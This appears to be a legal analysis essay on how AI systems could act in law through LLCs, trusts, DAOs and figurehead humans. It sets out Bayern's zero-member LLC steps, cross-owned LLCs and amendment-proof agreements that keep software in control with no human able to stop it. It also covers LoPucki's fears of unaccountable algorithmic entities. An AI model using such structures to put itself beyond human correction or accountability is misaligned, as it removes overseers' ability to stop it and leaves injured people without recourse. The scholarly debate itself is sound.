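# How AI Systems Could Act in Law Through Companies, Trusts, DAOs and Human Proxies

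## What a company or trust gives whoever controls it

No legal system treats an artificial intelligence (AI) system as a person, so an AI system cannot own a bank balance, sign a lease or bring a lawsuit in its own name. A company can do all of these things. So can a human being who holds money in trust. If software makes the company's decisions, or if the human does whatever the software directs, the software ends up with much of what it formally lacks. Practical legal standing is a useful name for that position: the ability to own, contract, sue and answer suits in effect, through an entity or person the law already recognises. (Standing to sue is something narrower, the court requirement that a claimant has suffered an injury the court can remedy.)

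The idea is older than today's AI models. Maxwell (2011), in *StorJ*, a short essay on a Bitcoin wiki, imagined a file-storage service that would earn bitcoins, rent its own servers and perhaps set up a corporation through web forms to own its assets. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that American company statutes already let software run a business with no human owner. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, doubted parts of that argument but agreed that the result was achievable and thought it dangerous.

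### Legal persons

A legal person is anyone or anything the law lets hold rights and duties. Most legal systems recognise two kinds, as Chesterman explains in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026). Natural persons have this status because they are human. Juridical persons are non-human bodies, most often corporations, to which a legal system has granted particular rights and duties. Indian temples, one New Zealand river and Ecuador's whole ecosystem also have this status. A state could grant AI systems this status too, though Chesterman thinks that no state has to and that, for now, none should.

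On LoPucki's account of American law, ships, animals and trees are not legal entities, and algorithms are property. A corporate group is not a legal entity either. If a well-known business is made up of forty companies, each company is a legal person but the group is not.

English law starts from the same premise. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English private law applies to new technology, issued one on AI harms on 7 July 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, the statement starts from the position that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable, so responsibility has to fall on people and companies. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements. The tribunal found this argument remarkable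 and held the airline responsible. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, read the ruling as a direct refusal to treat an AI system as a separate party from whoever deploys it.

### The thin conception of personhood

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, uses a deliberately thin conception of legal personhood. It covers the basic functions of private law, the law of dealings between individuals and businesses: owning property, making contracts, suing and being sued, joining a partnership, holding shares, and acting as a principal (who appoints others to act) or an agent (who acts for a principal). The formal definition draws on the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who in 1917 sorted legal relations into basic types such as rights, duties and powers. Anything to which the law can ascribe even one such relation is a person in this sense, so legal persons can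 differ in which relations they have.

American corporations have won constitutional protection for political speech and against unreasonable searches. LoPucki counts these among the rights that a company run by software would enjoy, but Bayern, in *Autonomous Organizations*, excludes constitutional rights from his argument. Corporations have never had all the rights that humans have, only those that statutes and the US Supreme Court have granted them. *What Can Autonomous Corporations Teach Us About Legal Personhood?* (2021), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, calls this "restricted personhood."

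The software's moral status does not matter either. Chesterman separates instrumental grounds for personhood, such as simpler commerce or clearer responsibility, from inherent grounds, which rest on an entity's moral worth. A shipping company is a person on instrumental grounds alone, and putting software in charge of it would not change that. A registrar can therefore examine such a company without taking a view on whether machines are conscious. The software also does not have to be intelligent. Bayern's only technical requirement is a verifiable state, roughly an output that others can check, and the same legal technique would work for a vending-machine program or, in principle, an animal.

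### Why control of the decisions is enough

Someone or something has to make a company's decisions, and in a corporation that is ordinarily the board of directors. Whoever makes those decisions can use the company's legal capacities. If the board resolves to buy a warehouse, the company buys a warehouse. If the company's governing contract makes a program's output count as the company's decision, the program can buy one through the company. A robot could buy a house this way, although Bayern supposes that a hundred lawyers, asked whether a robot can buy a house, would probably all say no. The deed would name the company, since it cannot name the robot.

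Where the power to decide sits depends on the legal form.

- In a corporation, shareholders own the shares and normally elect a board, which manages the business.
- A limited liability company (LLC) is a flexible American form. Its owners, called members, settle most things in a private contract, the operating agreement, and either run the business themselves or leave it to managers.
- In a trust, a trustee legally owns property but must use it as the trust's terms require. LoPucki counts trusts among legal entities, though in common-law countries it is usually the trustee who holds title and goes to court.
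- A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that leaves its rules and funds to programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common. If nobody has registered it, its status is doubtful. Bayern gives three likely answers: nothing at all in law, an unincorporated nonprofit association, or a general partnership.

People have long tried to govern property by fixed instructions, including through trusts. An American cannot leave money to a cat but can set up a trust whose terms direct spending on the cat. Bayern describes such a trust as an algorithm that humans carry out, and sees little practical difference between it and an operating agreement that gives effect to computer code.

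In a small business, the same people usually own, manage and control the company, but the arrangements discussed here separate these roles. Ownership is the claim on profits and assets, management is the formal authority to act for the company, and control is the power to decide what it actually does. A nonprofit corporation may have no shareholders or members, only directors who choose their own successors, so it has managers but no owners. Bayern points out that an LLC's operating agreement can make its members and managers "powerless figureheads". Humans then remain the owners and managers, but someone or something else has control. Under LoPucki's test, an algorithm controls an entity only if it makes the entity's decisions without human participation and the human who created the algorithm can no longer modify it.

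### Four degrees of human control

Maxwell's storage service is a convenient test case. Customers pay in bitcoin, starting with enough for 24 hours of hosting and one download, and the program deletes a file if the balance stays negative too long. It sets prices from its costs and spends its earnings on copying itself to new servers. It cannot find new hosts itself, so it invites humans to supply the instructions and start-up money, and repays them with interest if the new copy does well. If an LLC owned the business, the LLC's public paperwork could look much the same at each of the first three degrees below, and falsely naming a member could make the fourth look the same too.

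| Degree of human control | How the storage business runs |
|---|---|
| A human decides | The program suggests prices and servers. The owner approves each contract. |
| A human supervises | The program sets prices and rents servers by itself. The owner reviews the results and can overrule it or switch it off. |
| A human is present in name only | The operating agreement makes the program's output binding. A person signs what it produces and has no real power to refuse. |
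| No human is present | The program decides, and no human is a member or manager. It hires people for any task that needs one. |

An AI's title is a poor guide to how much control it has. *Algorithms as Legal Entities* describes VITAL, a program with a nominal seat on a company's board. Its vote carried no real power, and people largely regarded the appointment as a gimmick, so that company belongs in the first row of the table. The article then describes the opposite case, in which an LLC binds itself to enter contracts as an algorithm decides and the human agents are formalities.

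It is hard to distinguish a human who supervises the software from one who is present in name only. The difference depends more on what the human could do, which outsiders can rarely see, than on what the human usually does. An owner who never opens the accounts is a bad supervisor, but she is still a supervisor as long as she can rewrite the operating agreement. Bayern makes a similar point about a founder who stays on as sole member only to satisfy a statute that requires one. Unless the agreement blocks amendment, that founder can change it at any time and keep the gains, so the software stays free only as long as the founder allows it.

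The last row describes what LoPucki calls an algorithmic entity. Lawyers dispute whether a zero-member LLC, one whose last owner has withdrawn, can be one. The broader term "software-controlled entity" covers any company or trust in which software in fact makes the decisions, with or without figureheads.

### Limited liability and the internal affairs doctrine

Limited liability is the rule that a company's owners do not normally have to pay its debts. If the storage LLC loses its customers' files and owes them more than it has, the customers can pursue the company's bitcoins and servers but ordinarily not the member's house. Courts make an exception, known as piercing the corporate veil, when someone uses the company to commit fraud or injustice.

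The rule does not excuse a person's own wrongs either. Bayern notes that an LLC shields its members from liability as members, but that a programmer who carelessly releases a dangerous system probably remains liable for doing so. LoPucki warns that a founder who gives the program a general goal and then surrenders control may escape conviction for any crime it later directs, because prosecutors may be unable to prove intent. A lesser charge of reckless launching would remain. These positions are compatible, because carelessness at launch can support a claim for damages even where nobody intended the harmful act.

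People who never register an entity may lack this protection from liability. According to *The regulation of DAOs from a German perspective* (von Rosenstiel, 2025), an unregistered, token-governed DAO counts as a civil-law partnership in Germany, and every token holder is fully and personally liable as a partner.

Under the internal affairs doctrine, a company's internal governance follows the law of the place where it was formed. If the storage LLC forms in one American state and does all its business in another, the second state's courts will use the first state's statute to determine who may make decisions for it. Bayern argues that a single permissive state could therefore be enough, since a founder can choose to form the company there. The company is still subject to local rules on fraud, injury and licensing.

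Some governments have a financial reason to be permissive. By LoPucki's figures, Delaware got more than a quarter of its 2005 revenue from selling company charters. LoPucki also objects to calling company law "internal", because it determines who can control a company and what the public can learn about them, and both affect outsiders who never agreed to the rules.

### The unaccountable company and the missing address

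LoPucki fears an actor with a company's powers and nobody to hold to account. A program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom in bitcoin can commit the crime without a company, but it needs one to spend the proceeds in the ordinary economy, where it would have to lease premises, open a bank account or sue a supplier. The company gives it the legal identity to do these things, and if no human controls the company, there is nobody to imprison or shame into stopping. A court that dissolved one such company would also leave its duplicates in other jurisdictions untouched.

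According to LoPucki, Bayern argues that software gains almost nothing from controlling a company or trust that it could not get from one willing human or company. The owners of an existing business can already let a program make every decision. LoPucki replies that needing a willing human matters, because nearly anyone would refuse to go further at some point, and the police can threaten a person who doesn't. That reply seems right when no human is involved any longer, but it is weaker when a figurehead remains, because a court can punish the figurehead, who may have no power to change what the software does.

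The opposite fear is that AI will act with no identifiable person or company to hold responsible. Bayern imagines software that belongs to no company and has no known owner or location, yet breaks a supply contract or sends a delivery drone into someone's car. When a program has an identifiable user, ordinary law copes well enough by treating the program as the user's instrument. Chesterman compares its errors to a slip of the pen, which binds the writer. If no user can be identified, the injured party has nobody obvious to sue, though the designer might be liable for negligence if they can be found.

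A company could make AI systems easier to hold accountable. Bayern suggests that the state let software run an LLC, which could continue only if it paid an annual fee, kept a digital channel open for court papers and satisfied judgments against it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel and co-authors, proposes an "algorithmic corporation" that AI systems would run and humans would own. It would hold property, make contracts and litigate in its own name, which would tie the acts of many shifting copies and sub-agents to a particular human owner.

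Letting software use companies gives it access to property and courts, but barring it from them may leave some software operating with no company at all. Which rule is better depends largely on whether the company comes with an owner, some assets and a working address, or only a name.

### Four questions for any arrangement

Blycha and colleagues, who are promoting a registry for AI agents, list six questions that the law must be able to answer about every act an agent performs, including whom it acts for and who is liable for the harm. Four questions are enough to judge a whole arrangement. Ideally, the answer to all four is the same accountable human, an identifiable person with real control over the entity and legal responsibility for what it does. The answers may well be different people, or nobody.

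- Who decides? The register will seldom reveal this. Under the uniform LLC act that several American states follow, the public certificate gives little more than a name, an address and an agent to receive court papers, and the operating agreement stays private. That agreement, or the charter or trust terms, determines whose output becomes the entity's act.
- Who can stop it? A legal power to overrule the software counts for little without the passwords, cryptographic keys or server accounts needed to use it, and the keys alone may give no right to use them.
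- Who pays? The entity's own assets and insurance come first, then anyone whose own wrongdoing contributed to the loss.
- Who can be found? Court papers must reach someone able to respond, or the entity will lose by default. Behind that contact there should be a beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the entity, whoever's name is on the paperwork.

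## Judging an LLC run by software

In an LLC with no members, a program can make every decision and nobody inside the company can stop it. Bayern described this zero-member LLC in 2014 and was still defending it in 2019. The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen had already imagined an ownerless corporation in 1986, one that had bought back all its own shares. Bayern added a way to reach a similar result with an ordinary LLC.

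The argument starts from the premise that parties to a contract can tie a legal consequence to anything they can check afterwards, such as the temperature on a given day, so they can also tie one to a program's output. Bayern develops this point in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017), where he treats agreements and algorithms as having the same structure. An LLC's operating agreement is a contract, so it can give a program's output the force of a members' vote.

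### The four steps

Bayern's procedure needs one cooperative human at the start and none afterwards.

1. A founder files the usual paperwork for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as the software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the company the equipment the software runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

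Forming a one-member company is routine today, but it once looked like a loophole. In 1938 one commentator found almost no statute expressly authorising one-person corporations, and in 1953 another thought it "most doubtful" that anyone had designed the corporate form for such a business. Courts mostly accepted them anyway. Bayern takes this history as a sign that company law readily absorbs new structures. It is fair evidence that judges tolerate them, but a one-person company still has a person whom a court can question.

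The operating agreement could fail for vagueness. Lauren Scholz has argued that contracts that defer to algorithms may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements and that a founder can make the terms as precise as necessary. That reply works well for a program like Maxwell's storage service, which sets its prices from its costs, but less well for a modern AI agent that may give two different answers to the same question and whose supplier replaces it with a new version every few months. A judge may be unable to tell what the company agreed to unless the operating agreement identifies which version counts and what record proves its decision.

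Transferring property to an LLC raises no legal difficulty, since LLCs can own machines and copyrights, but it assumes that the founder owns the software. A founder who builds on a commercial AI model has only a customer account to hand over. The supplier can stop the company by closing that account, even though the operating agreement doesn't name the supplier.

Even after these steps, the state can dissolve the company for breaking the rules that apply to every LLC. The software also has to hire a lawyer when the company needs one, or the company will lose lawsuits by default. Bayern suggests that the founder could retain a lawyer from the start, with power only to defend claims.

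That leaves the founder's withdrawal, which has drawn nearly all the criticism.

### What happens when the last member leaves

An LLC can lose its last member for innocent reasons. In Bayern's example, a family company passes from one parent to the other, and then to whichever children choose to join within thirty days of the second parent's death. Until a child joins, the company has no members. Legislators therefore had to decide what should happen to a memberless LLC, and not all states chose the same rule.

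The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by the states, drafts the uniform act as a model for legislatures to adopt. Under the 2006 version, an LLC dissolves on "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". Bayern reads this as a default rule, which an operating agreement can override. The act lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the list includes court-ordered dissolution for fraud or oppression but not the 90-day limit. In 2014 Bayern acknowledged that the omission might be an oversight. By 2019 he could cite an official comment on the 2013 revision, according to which all the dissolution rules are defaults except those on dissolution by a court or state officials. This comment is the best evidence that an LLC can last without members.

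New York's statute looks more generous at first. An LLC there dissolves "at any time there are no members", subject to an exception. In a post for the Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Bayern stresses that the exception lasts "one hundred eighty days or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. The agreement could presumably set a period of a thousand years.

But under this exception, the company avoids dissolution only if, within the period, the last member's legal representative agrees in writing to continue it and either joins it or nominates somebody who will. The period is therefore a deadline for finding a new member. A founder who set the deadline a thousand years away might delay dissolution for that long, but a judge could just as well hold that legislators meant to allow only a temporary gap between members.

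Delaware follows New York's pattern, with 90 days as the usual period. An LLC with no members dissolves unless the last member's personal representative agrees in time to continue it and to admit a new member, or somebody joins under a clause for that event. In both states the new member's admission is backdated to when the last member left, so the LLC is treated as never having been without a member. Delaware's statute also defines an LLC as having one or more members. But it declares a policy of giving "maximum effect" to freedom of contract, and Bayern relies on that policy for his wider claim that founders can arrange an LLC as they like. Even so, his reading is stronger under the uniform act than in New York or Delaware.

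### Scherer's case for dissolution

Scherer (2018) made the most sustained case against the fourth step in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*. He examined New York's LLC statute and three based on the uniform act (Florida's, Washington's and Wyoming's), and concluded that no court would let an LLC continue after losing its only member.

His most direct argument is that New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so an organisation of no persons cannot be one. Bayern answers that this definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the dissolution section plainly deals with companies that have lost every member. If the definition does not end the company on its first day without members, a court can hardly use it to decide on which later day the company ends. Bayern adds that the Uniform Law Commission has told its drafters since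 1953 to keep substantive rules out of definitions. His reply defeats the argument from the definition alone, but it does not address the condition attached to New York's exception, which is a substantive rule.

Scherer also relies on provisions that give an LLC's members or managers control of it. But the uniform act defines a "member-managed" LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so the label does not prove that a member exists. The argument from pronouns is weaker still. New York's statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which Scherer reads as a powerful signal that the legislature meant humans to keep ultimate control. But companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, and nobody thinks the pronoun forbids it.

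Bayern's own counter-examples need care too. He cites Virginia, where an LLC can begin with no members, and North Carolina, which deleted its requirement of at least one initial member. He also cites the uniform act's provision for "shelf" LLCs, which a promoter registers and holds until somebody wants to use them. These examples show that legislators knew of LLCs without members. Bayern admits that a shelf company differs from one that runs a business, but the difference is larger than he suggests. Under the 2006 act, the filing for a shelf company lapsed unless an organiser reported within 90 days that the company had a member. The company counted as formed only from the day that member joined, so it could not buy a warehouse or sign a lease before then.

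Even if Scherer is right that a memberless LLC must dissolve, it would not cease to exist immediately. He quotes a 1934 New York appellate ruling that dissolution meant a corporation's "utter extinction", but New York's highest court reversed that decision the following year. A dissolved LLC today goes through a winding-up period, sometimes lasting years, in which it can collect debts, sell property, sue and answer suits. Bayern suggests that software could run this phase too. However, under the uniform act's default rule, the last member's legal representative may wind up a memberless company, and the purpose of winding up is to close the business. Dissolution would therefore make the LLC a poor long-term vehicle for software, but people who had dealt with it could still enforce their contracts.

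Scherer's argument from the purpose of the LLC statutes is stronger than his argument from their wording. Legislators wrote the statutes to give human owners a flexible way of doing business together. Scherer argues that a reading that uses this flexibility to remove the humans defeats that purpose, and that judges would reject it as they reject other technical abuses. This objection applies even if the LLC has a member, so a founder cannot avoid it just by adding one.

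### Keeping members who cannot interfere

Adding a member does escape the dispute about dissolution, and Bayern describes three ways to do it.

In the cross-ownership version, the founder forms two LLCs, A and B, each with an operating agreement that requires it to follow software's decisions. A admits B as a member, B admits A, and the founder leaves both. Each company still has a member, so the 90-day period never starts, yet no human owns either company. Corporate law restricts a similar arrangement. Delaware's statute, for example, bars a subsidiary from voting shares it holds in its parent corporation, because the parent's directors could otherwise use those votes to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes typically lack this rule, and Bayern's design doesn't require either company to vote.

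Two companies that own each other are vulnerable in several ways. If company A ends, perhaps because the state dissolved it over unpaid fees, B loses its only member, which reopens the argument about memberless companies. A legislature could also forbid one software-run company to own another. A bank officer who traces A's ownership will find that A and B own each other, and will have good reason to ask for the operating agreements.

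The next version keeps human members but makes the agreement so hard to amend that they cannot use their power. Bayern borrows the term "vetogate" from political science, where it means a point at which opponents can block a bill. His extreme example is an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and each paid a small sum to join. Any new decision or amendment needs 990 votes, and 20 members have promised in advance to vote no. That leaves at most 980 yes votes, so the members cannot change anything and the software keeps running the LLC.

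A founder would seldom need many people to protect the software from interference. Four people who like the project could require their own unanimous consent before anyone interferes with the software, and sign separate contracts agreeing neither to interfere nor to ask a court to dissolve the company.

Members of a blocked company can still ask a court to dissolve it. The court can do so when it is no longer reasonably practicable to run the company under its operating agreement, and the uniform act does not let the agreement remove that power. Judges use it sparingly. A New York appellate court called dissolution "a drastic remedy" and asked whether the company could still pursue its purpose under the agreement. An LLC set up to follow a program, and still following it, would probably pass that test, but a figurehead who wants out can at least get a hearing. A zero-member LLC has no member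 to apply, and in the cross-owned pair the only possible applicant is the other company, which software also runs.

In the simplest version, the founder skips the fourth step, stays on as sole member and lets the software decide without ever intervening. This requires no new reading of any statute, and anyone who can form an LLC can do it. Bayern has a low opinion of it because the founder can always take back control. Creditors may also reach the value of the company if the founder goes bankrupt, and the company has no members if the founder dies with no successor in place. But the uniform act allows an operating agreement to say that it can be amended only if an outsider approves or some condition is met, so a founder can give up control while remaining the owner.

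| Construction | Members on paper | Degree of human control | Who inside can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-member LLC | None | No human is present | Nobody |
| Two LLCs that own each other | One LLC in each | No human is present | Only the other company, which software also runs |
| Agreement too hard to amend | Several humans, or a thousand | A human is present in name only | Nearly all the members together, or one who persuades a court |
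| One cooperative owner | One human | A human supervises, at least in law | The owner, at any time |

Scherer's arguments from definitions and dissolution rules apply only to the zero-member LLC. He has conceded that an AI system could control an LLC in practice, and that he could find no provision that would obviously prevent it. His broader argument, from purpose, applies fully to the cross-owned pair, which exists only to satisfy a formality. It applies less strongly to the blocked agreement, since business partners often give one another vetoes for ordinary reasons, and hardly at all to the cooperative owner, who can step in at any time.

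For a registrar or a bank, the zero-member LLC is therefore the least urgent of the four. A founder who wants software in charge can get most of the benefit by keeping a nominal member, without making the company depend on a disputed clause.

### Whether a court would call it absurd

Bayern does not think courts should follow a statute's wording to an absurd result, but he replies to the argument from purpose that nobody has identified the absurdity. LLCs already exist without members for short periods, and software already commits companies to contracts whenever a website accepts an order. If each is tolerable alone, critics have to explain what goes wrong when one company combines them.

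Critics of software-run LLCs also have to say how much control by software is too much. A payroll program that grants scheduled pay rises directs its company a little, and an operating agreement that hands every decision to a program directs it completely. Many automatic rules and supermajority clauses fall between the two. The word "algorithm" does not settle where the limit is, since it can also describe a written procedure that humans carry out by hand. Bayern argues that any test strict enough to catch the software-run LLC will also catch respectable arrangements. He imagines a fund that awards grants to anyone who produces a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Its backers might want it to have no members, so that no member can favour particular applicants.

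This is a good argument against a vague test but a weaker one against a clear test. Judges often draw lines along a continuum, and it would be easy to require that every LLC have, directly or through other companies, at least one human who can change its agreement. But the statutes contain no such requirement, which is a problem for Scherer. A court would have to invent it, and many judges would prefer to leave that to the legislature.

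Bayern's other reply is that a dispute is unlikely to reach a judge on the day the founder leaves. Suppose that a robot, acting through its LLC, buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot runs the LLC, and they sue. Bayern asks what wrong they have suffered and what the court should do about it. Should the seller get the house back and keep the money? Should the state auction the house?

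The neighbours are easy opponents because they have almost no claim. A more difficult one would be a customer whom the LLC sues for an unpaid bill and who replies that the company dissolved months ago. A lender might also want to know whether anyone owes it money, or a state official might question a filing. Even these challengers might gain little, because a dissolved LLC can still sue and collect what it is owed, and a court could order it to close without undoing its past purchases and sales. If Bayern is wrong about the fourth step, a court would probably appoint someone it trusts to wind up the company in an orderly way. The software would lose control, but people who dealt with the company in good faith need not be hurt.

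No court is known to have ruled on a memberless LLC run by software, or on two LLCs that own each other so that software can run them. Bayern and Scherer cite cases about matters such as deadlocked owners, dissolved corporations and the force of statutory definitions, and both are predicting how judges would extend them. The lack of rulings is weak evidence either way. Nobody may have formed such a company, or one may exist but not be publicly known, since operating agreements are private and there may have been no dispute to reveal it.

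### One willing state

Bayern needs less from the courts than Scherer does. Because of the internal affairs doctrine, a favourable ruling in one state would be enough for Bayern, while his critics would need every state to reject his premises. One of those critics, LoPucki, has written that human survival may depend on rejecting them.

The same reasoning covers cross-ownership and blocked agreements, and Bayern notes that a founder could form the two halves of a cross-owned pair in different states, making the arrangement harder for a court to unravel. But this reasoning only shows how widely a favourable ruling would apply, and does not make one more likely. A state with unwelcome companies could also repeal the provisions Bayern relies on, as he accepts.

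Nor does the argument carry over easily to other countries, many of which have less flexible company statutes.

### Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom

*Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea against three European legal systems. The Swiss analysis, by the legal scholar Daniel Häusermann, is the least favourable to a company with no humans in it. A Swiss stock corporation cannot own all its own shares, because it may not vote them and nobody could then vote at the annual meeting that the law requires. The same reasoning rules out having a subsidiary hold all the shares of its parent. Swiss limited liability companies face a similar bar.

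Swiss law also requires a stock corporation to have at least one human director, whose duty of ultimate oversight nobody else can take over, and a limited liability company to have a human managing officer. Software can still run the business, and Häusermann thinks it could in practice make even the decisions reserved to a director, if somebody accepted the post on those terms. The company's acts would still be valid, but the director might be liable for the program's decisions as if he had made them himself, because courts may not accept handing power to software as a lawful delegation. A shareholder could promise to cover the director's losses.

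On this analysis, Swiss law permits a director who is present in name only but may hold that director personally liable. By contrast, Bayern assumes that figurehead members can take part in the American blocked agreement at little or no personal risk. The risk of liability gives the Swiss director a reason to keep watching the program, unless the indemnity is generous enough to remove that reason.

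The Swiss foundation, which has property and a purpose but never has members, comes closer to what Bayern wants. It could own an autonomous system that provides a public service. But it still needs a human board, usually of at least three people, and the government supervises it permanently. Häusermann doubts that a foundation could exist solely for the software's sake, because it would then benefit nobody.

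German lawyers have argued since 1915 about the *Keinmann-GmbH*, or "no-man company", a limited company that has lost its last owner. This can happen by accident, for example when a sole owner dies and leaves the shares to the company itself. Some writers hold that any act producing such a company is void, and a few think the company can last indefinitely. The prevailing view is that it can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One of the main objections has been that a company without members has no body able to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues point out that software could make them. Other objections remain, including that such companies would evade the law of foundations. A German limited company also still needs a human director.

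The closest British equivalent is the limited liability partnership (LLP), a hybrid of company and partnership. It needs two members, who may be companies. No rule dissolves it automatically if both leave at once, so in theory software could keep running it alone. But members must authenticate the accounts, so a memberless partnership would default on its filings and the registrar could eventually strike it off. Creditors could petition to wind it up sooner. Bayern and colleagues, who knew of no litigation on the point, think an LLP with two corporate members is more likely to last.

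### Whether the software becomes a person

Bayern claims that software gains the use of a company's legal capacities. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), the legal philosopher Visa Kurki asks whether it gains something more. He takes no position on whether American statutes permit a zero-member LLC, but asks, as a thought experiment, what would follow if they did.

Kurki's answer depends on whether anybody can revoke the arrangement. A bank might set up a subsidiary and leave all the subsidiary's trading to an AI. The subsidiary has its own assets and debts, and the bank may even have bound itself not to interfere with individual trades. But the bank owns the subsidiary and can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Kurki compares this to the Roman *peculium*, a fund with which a slave could trade and make contracts for as long as the master allowed. The slave did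 not become a legal person by running the fund, and neither does the AI by running the subsidiary, which is an extension of the bank.

The result changes if the founder leaves irrevocably. If an LLC could continue with no members and software in complete control, Kurki agrees that the AI would be a legal person, although an unusual one. In his example, an unpopular property tycoon wants to raise the value of his land, but nobody in the district will deal with him. He funds a company to promote business there, puts an AI in charge and gives up all control. If a customer then owes the company $5,000, only the company, which the AI administers, has a claim to the money. The tycoon benefits only as any other local landowner would. In a later book, Kurki adds that one might even say the company's artificial personhood had turned into a kind of natural personhood for the AI.

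The test again points towards personhood when two LLCs own each other. Each company has an owner on paper, but the software controls that owner, so no independent party can revoke anything. The blocked agreement is harder to classify. Kurki likens an AI that runs a company for a group of owners to a chief executive who carries out their shared intentions. Four enthusiasts may well have such intentions, but a thousand strangers who each took a small payment do not, and their power to revoke is only formal.

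Judges can use the test without relying on Kurki's wider theory. When someone presents a company as independent, a judge can ask whether anyone could end the software's control and take back the assets. If someone could, the claim to independence is weak, whatever the operating agreement provides.

Other writers welcome the prospect of software inside a company. In a 2023 *Science* essay, "Artificial intelligence and interspecific law", law professor Daniel Gervais and AI researcher John Nay argued that entities not directed by humans may soon enter the legal system as a new "species" of legal subject, and that the law is readier for them than many people believe. They thought that putting an AI inside a legal form would help to control it, because courts and regulators would have a defined target for legal action. They also proposed building legal rules into AI agents and training other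 AI systems to check compliance.

They argue for using legal forms to govern AI, but they do not settle what a New York or Delaware court would do with a company whose last member had left. The benefit they describe also depends on the form chosen. *How to Count AIs* proposes an algorithmic corporation to achieve the same benefit, but the corporation's human owners would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. An injured customer can sue a zero-member LLC and collect from whatever it still owns, but a court that wants the software to behave differently has no owner to summon.

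## Which company forms require a human

An LLC's owners can settle almost everything by contract, so they can easily fit software into one. Other forms have more fixed rules. To check one of these forms, an assessor needs the company statute of the place of formation and the entity's charter or partnership agreement, which together should be enough to answer five questions.

- Must the entity have an owner, and can the owner be another company?
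- Must a human manage it, or will any legal person do?
- Can the founders opt out of that requirement?
- Does the human have to exercise judgment, or only sign filings?
- Who can dismiss the human, and what happens while the post is empty?

Corporations look like the hardest form for software to control, because their directors usually have to be human.

### The rule that directors be human

LoPucki reports that no American jurisdiction lets an artificial entity sit on a corporation's board. Section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires a board of one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". California and Nevada have the same rule, according to *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*, a post on a corporate-law blog. More than half of American states have adopted the Model Business Corporation Act, under which "each corporation shall have a board of directors"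 unless the shareholders agree otherwise.

The United Kingdom is less strict: section 155 of its Companies Act requires only "at least one director who is a natural person". According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006), companies may fill the other seats, but one company cannot be another's sole director. Before 2006, there was no restriction on companies serving as directors, according to a 2017 post on Oxford Law Blogs. In 2015, Parliament passed a rule that would require every director to be human, but the official revised text of the Act still contains the 2006 version.

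In Germany, the statute on the GmbH, the ordinary private limited company, provides that "only a natural person of full legal capacity may be a director". *The status of the managing director*, a guide from the Berlin chamber of commerce (IHK), adds that the director must not have been convicted of offences such as fraud or failing to keep proper records before a bankruptcy.

### What a human board can leave to software

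A human board can still do whatever a program recommends, but directors must act in what they believe to be the company's best interests. A director who reads a program's proposal, finds it sensible and votes for it meets this duty. One who has promised to approve every proposal does not, although the minutes may look the same.

Delaware law limits how far directors can automate their own role. Only directors can sit on a board committee, so the board cannot appoint a program to one. A director can sign a consent in advance that takes effect when some event occurs, presumably including a program's output. But the consent has to take effect within 60 days, and the director can revoke it before it does. A founder therefore cannot use one signed consent to replace the director permanently.

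The same section protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. The experts must be persons. A director who relies directly on a program may lack this protection unless the program's output counts as a company record or an employee presents it. This gives a cautious board a reason to have a human present the output.

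The section sets no minimum level of attention, however. Burri, in *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence*, worries less about founders who plan to remove humans than about boards that grow complacent because the software is so useful. The programmers might then be the only people with real influence over the company, and company law has few rules for programmers. A company can also appoint a dormant director deliberately, and some paid nominees have held more than four thousand directorships each.

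British and German law each have a rule that might apply to the people behind such a board. In Britain, a person whose instructions the directors habitually follow is a "shadow director". Software cannot be one, because it is not a person, but a programmer who keeps steering it might be. In Germany, *§ 6 Directors* makes shareholders liable to the company if they knowingly, or through gross negligence, let a person barred from being a director run the business. They must compensate it for the damage that person causes by breaching duties owed to it. A court would have to stretch the word "person" to cover software. The claim also belongs to the company, which is unlikely to bring it while the software remains in charge.

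### Corporations without a board

In 1986 Dan-Cohen imagined an ownerless corporation with no humans in it. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes 2021) retells the story. Rupert Personless and some partners set up Personless Corporation to make widgets. It grows, hires workers and sells shares to the public, and professional managers take over when the founders retire. Eventually the company buys back all its shares, dismisses its employees and hands all management powers to computers. It still makes widgets, enforces its contracts, gives to local charities and supports friendly politicians. Dan-Cohen argued that its legal position had hardly changed, and that an "intelligent machine" might be a better picture of a large organisation than a person is.

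Under Delaware's present statute, this story would stall near the end. With no shareholders left, nobody could elect new directors, but existing directors stay in office until they resign or someone replaces them, so the company would keep its last human board for a while. The computers could not simply take over from that board. Section 141 says a board shall manage the company "except as may be otherwise provided", including in the certificate of incorporation, but the certificate has to give the board's powers and duties to some other "person or persons". That can include an LLC but not a computer.

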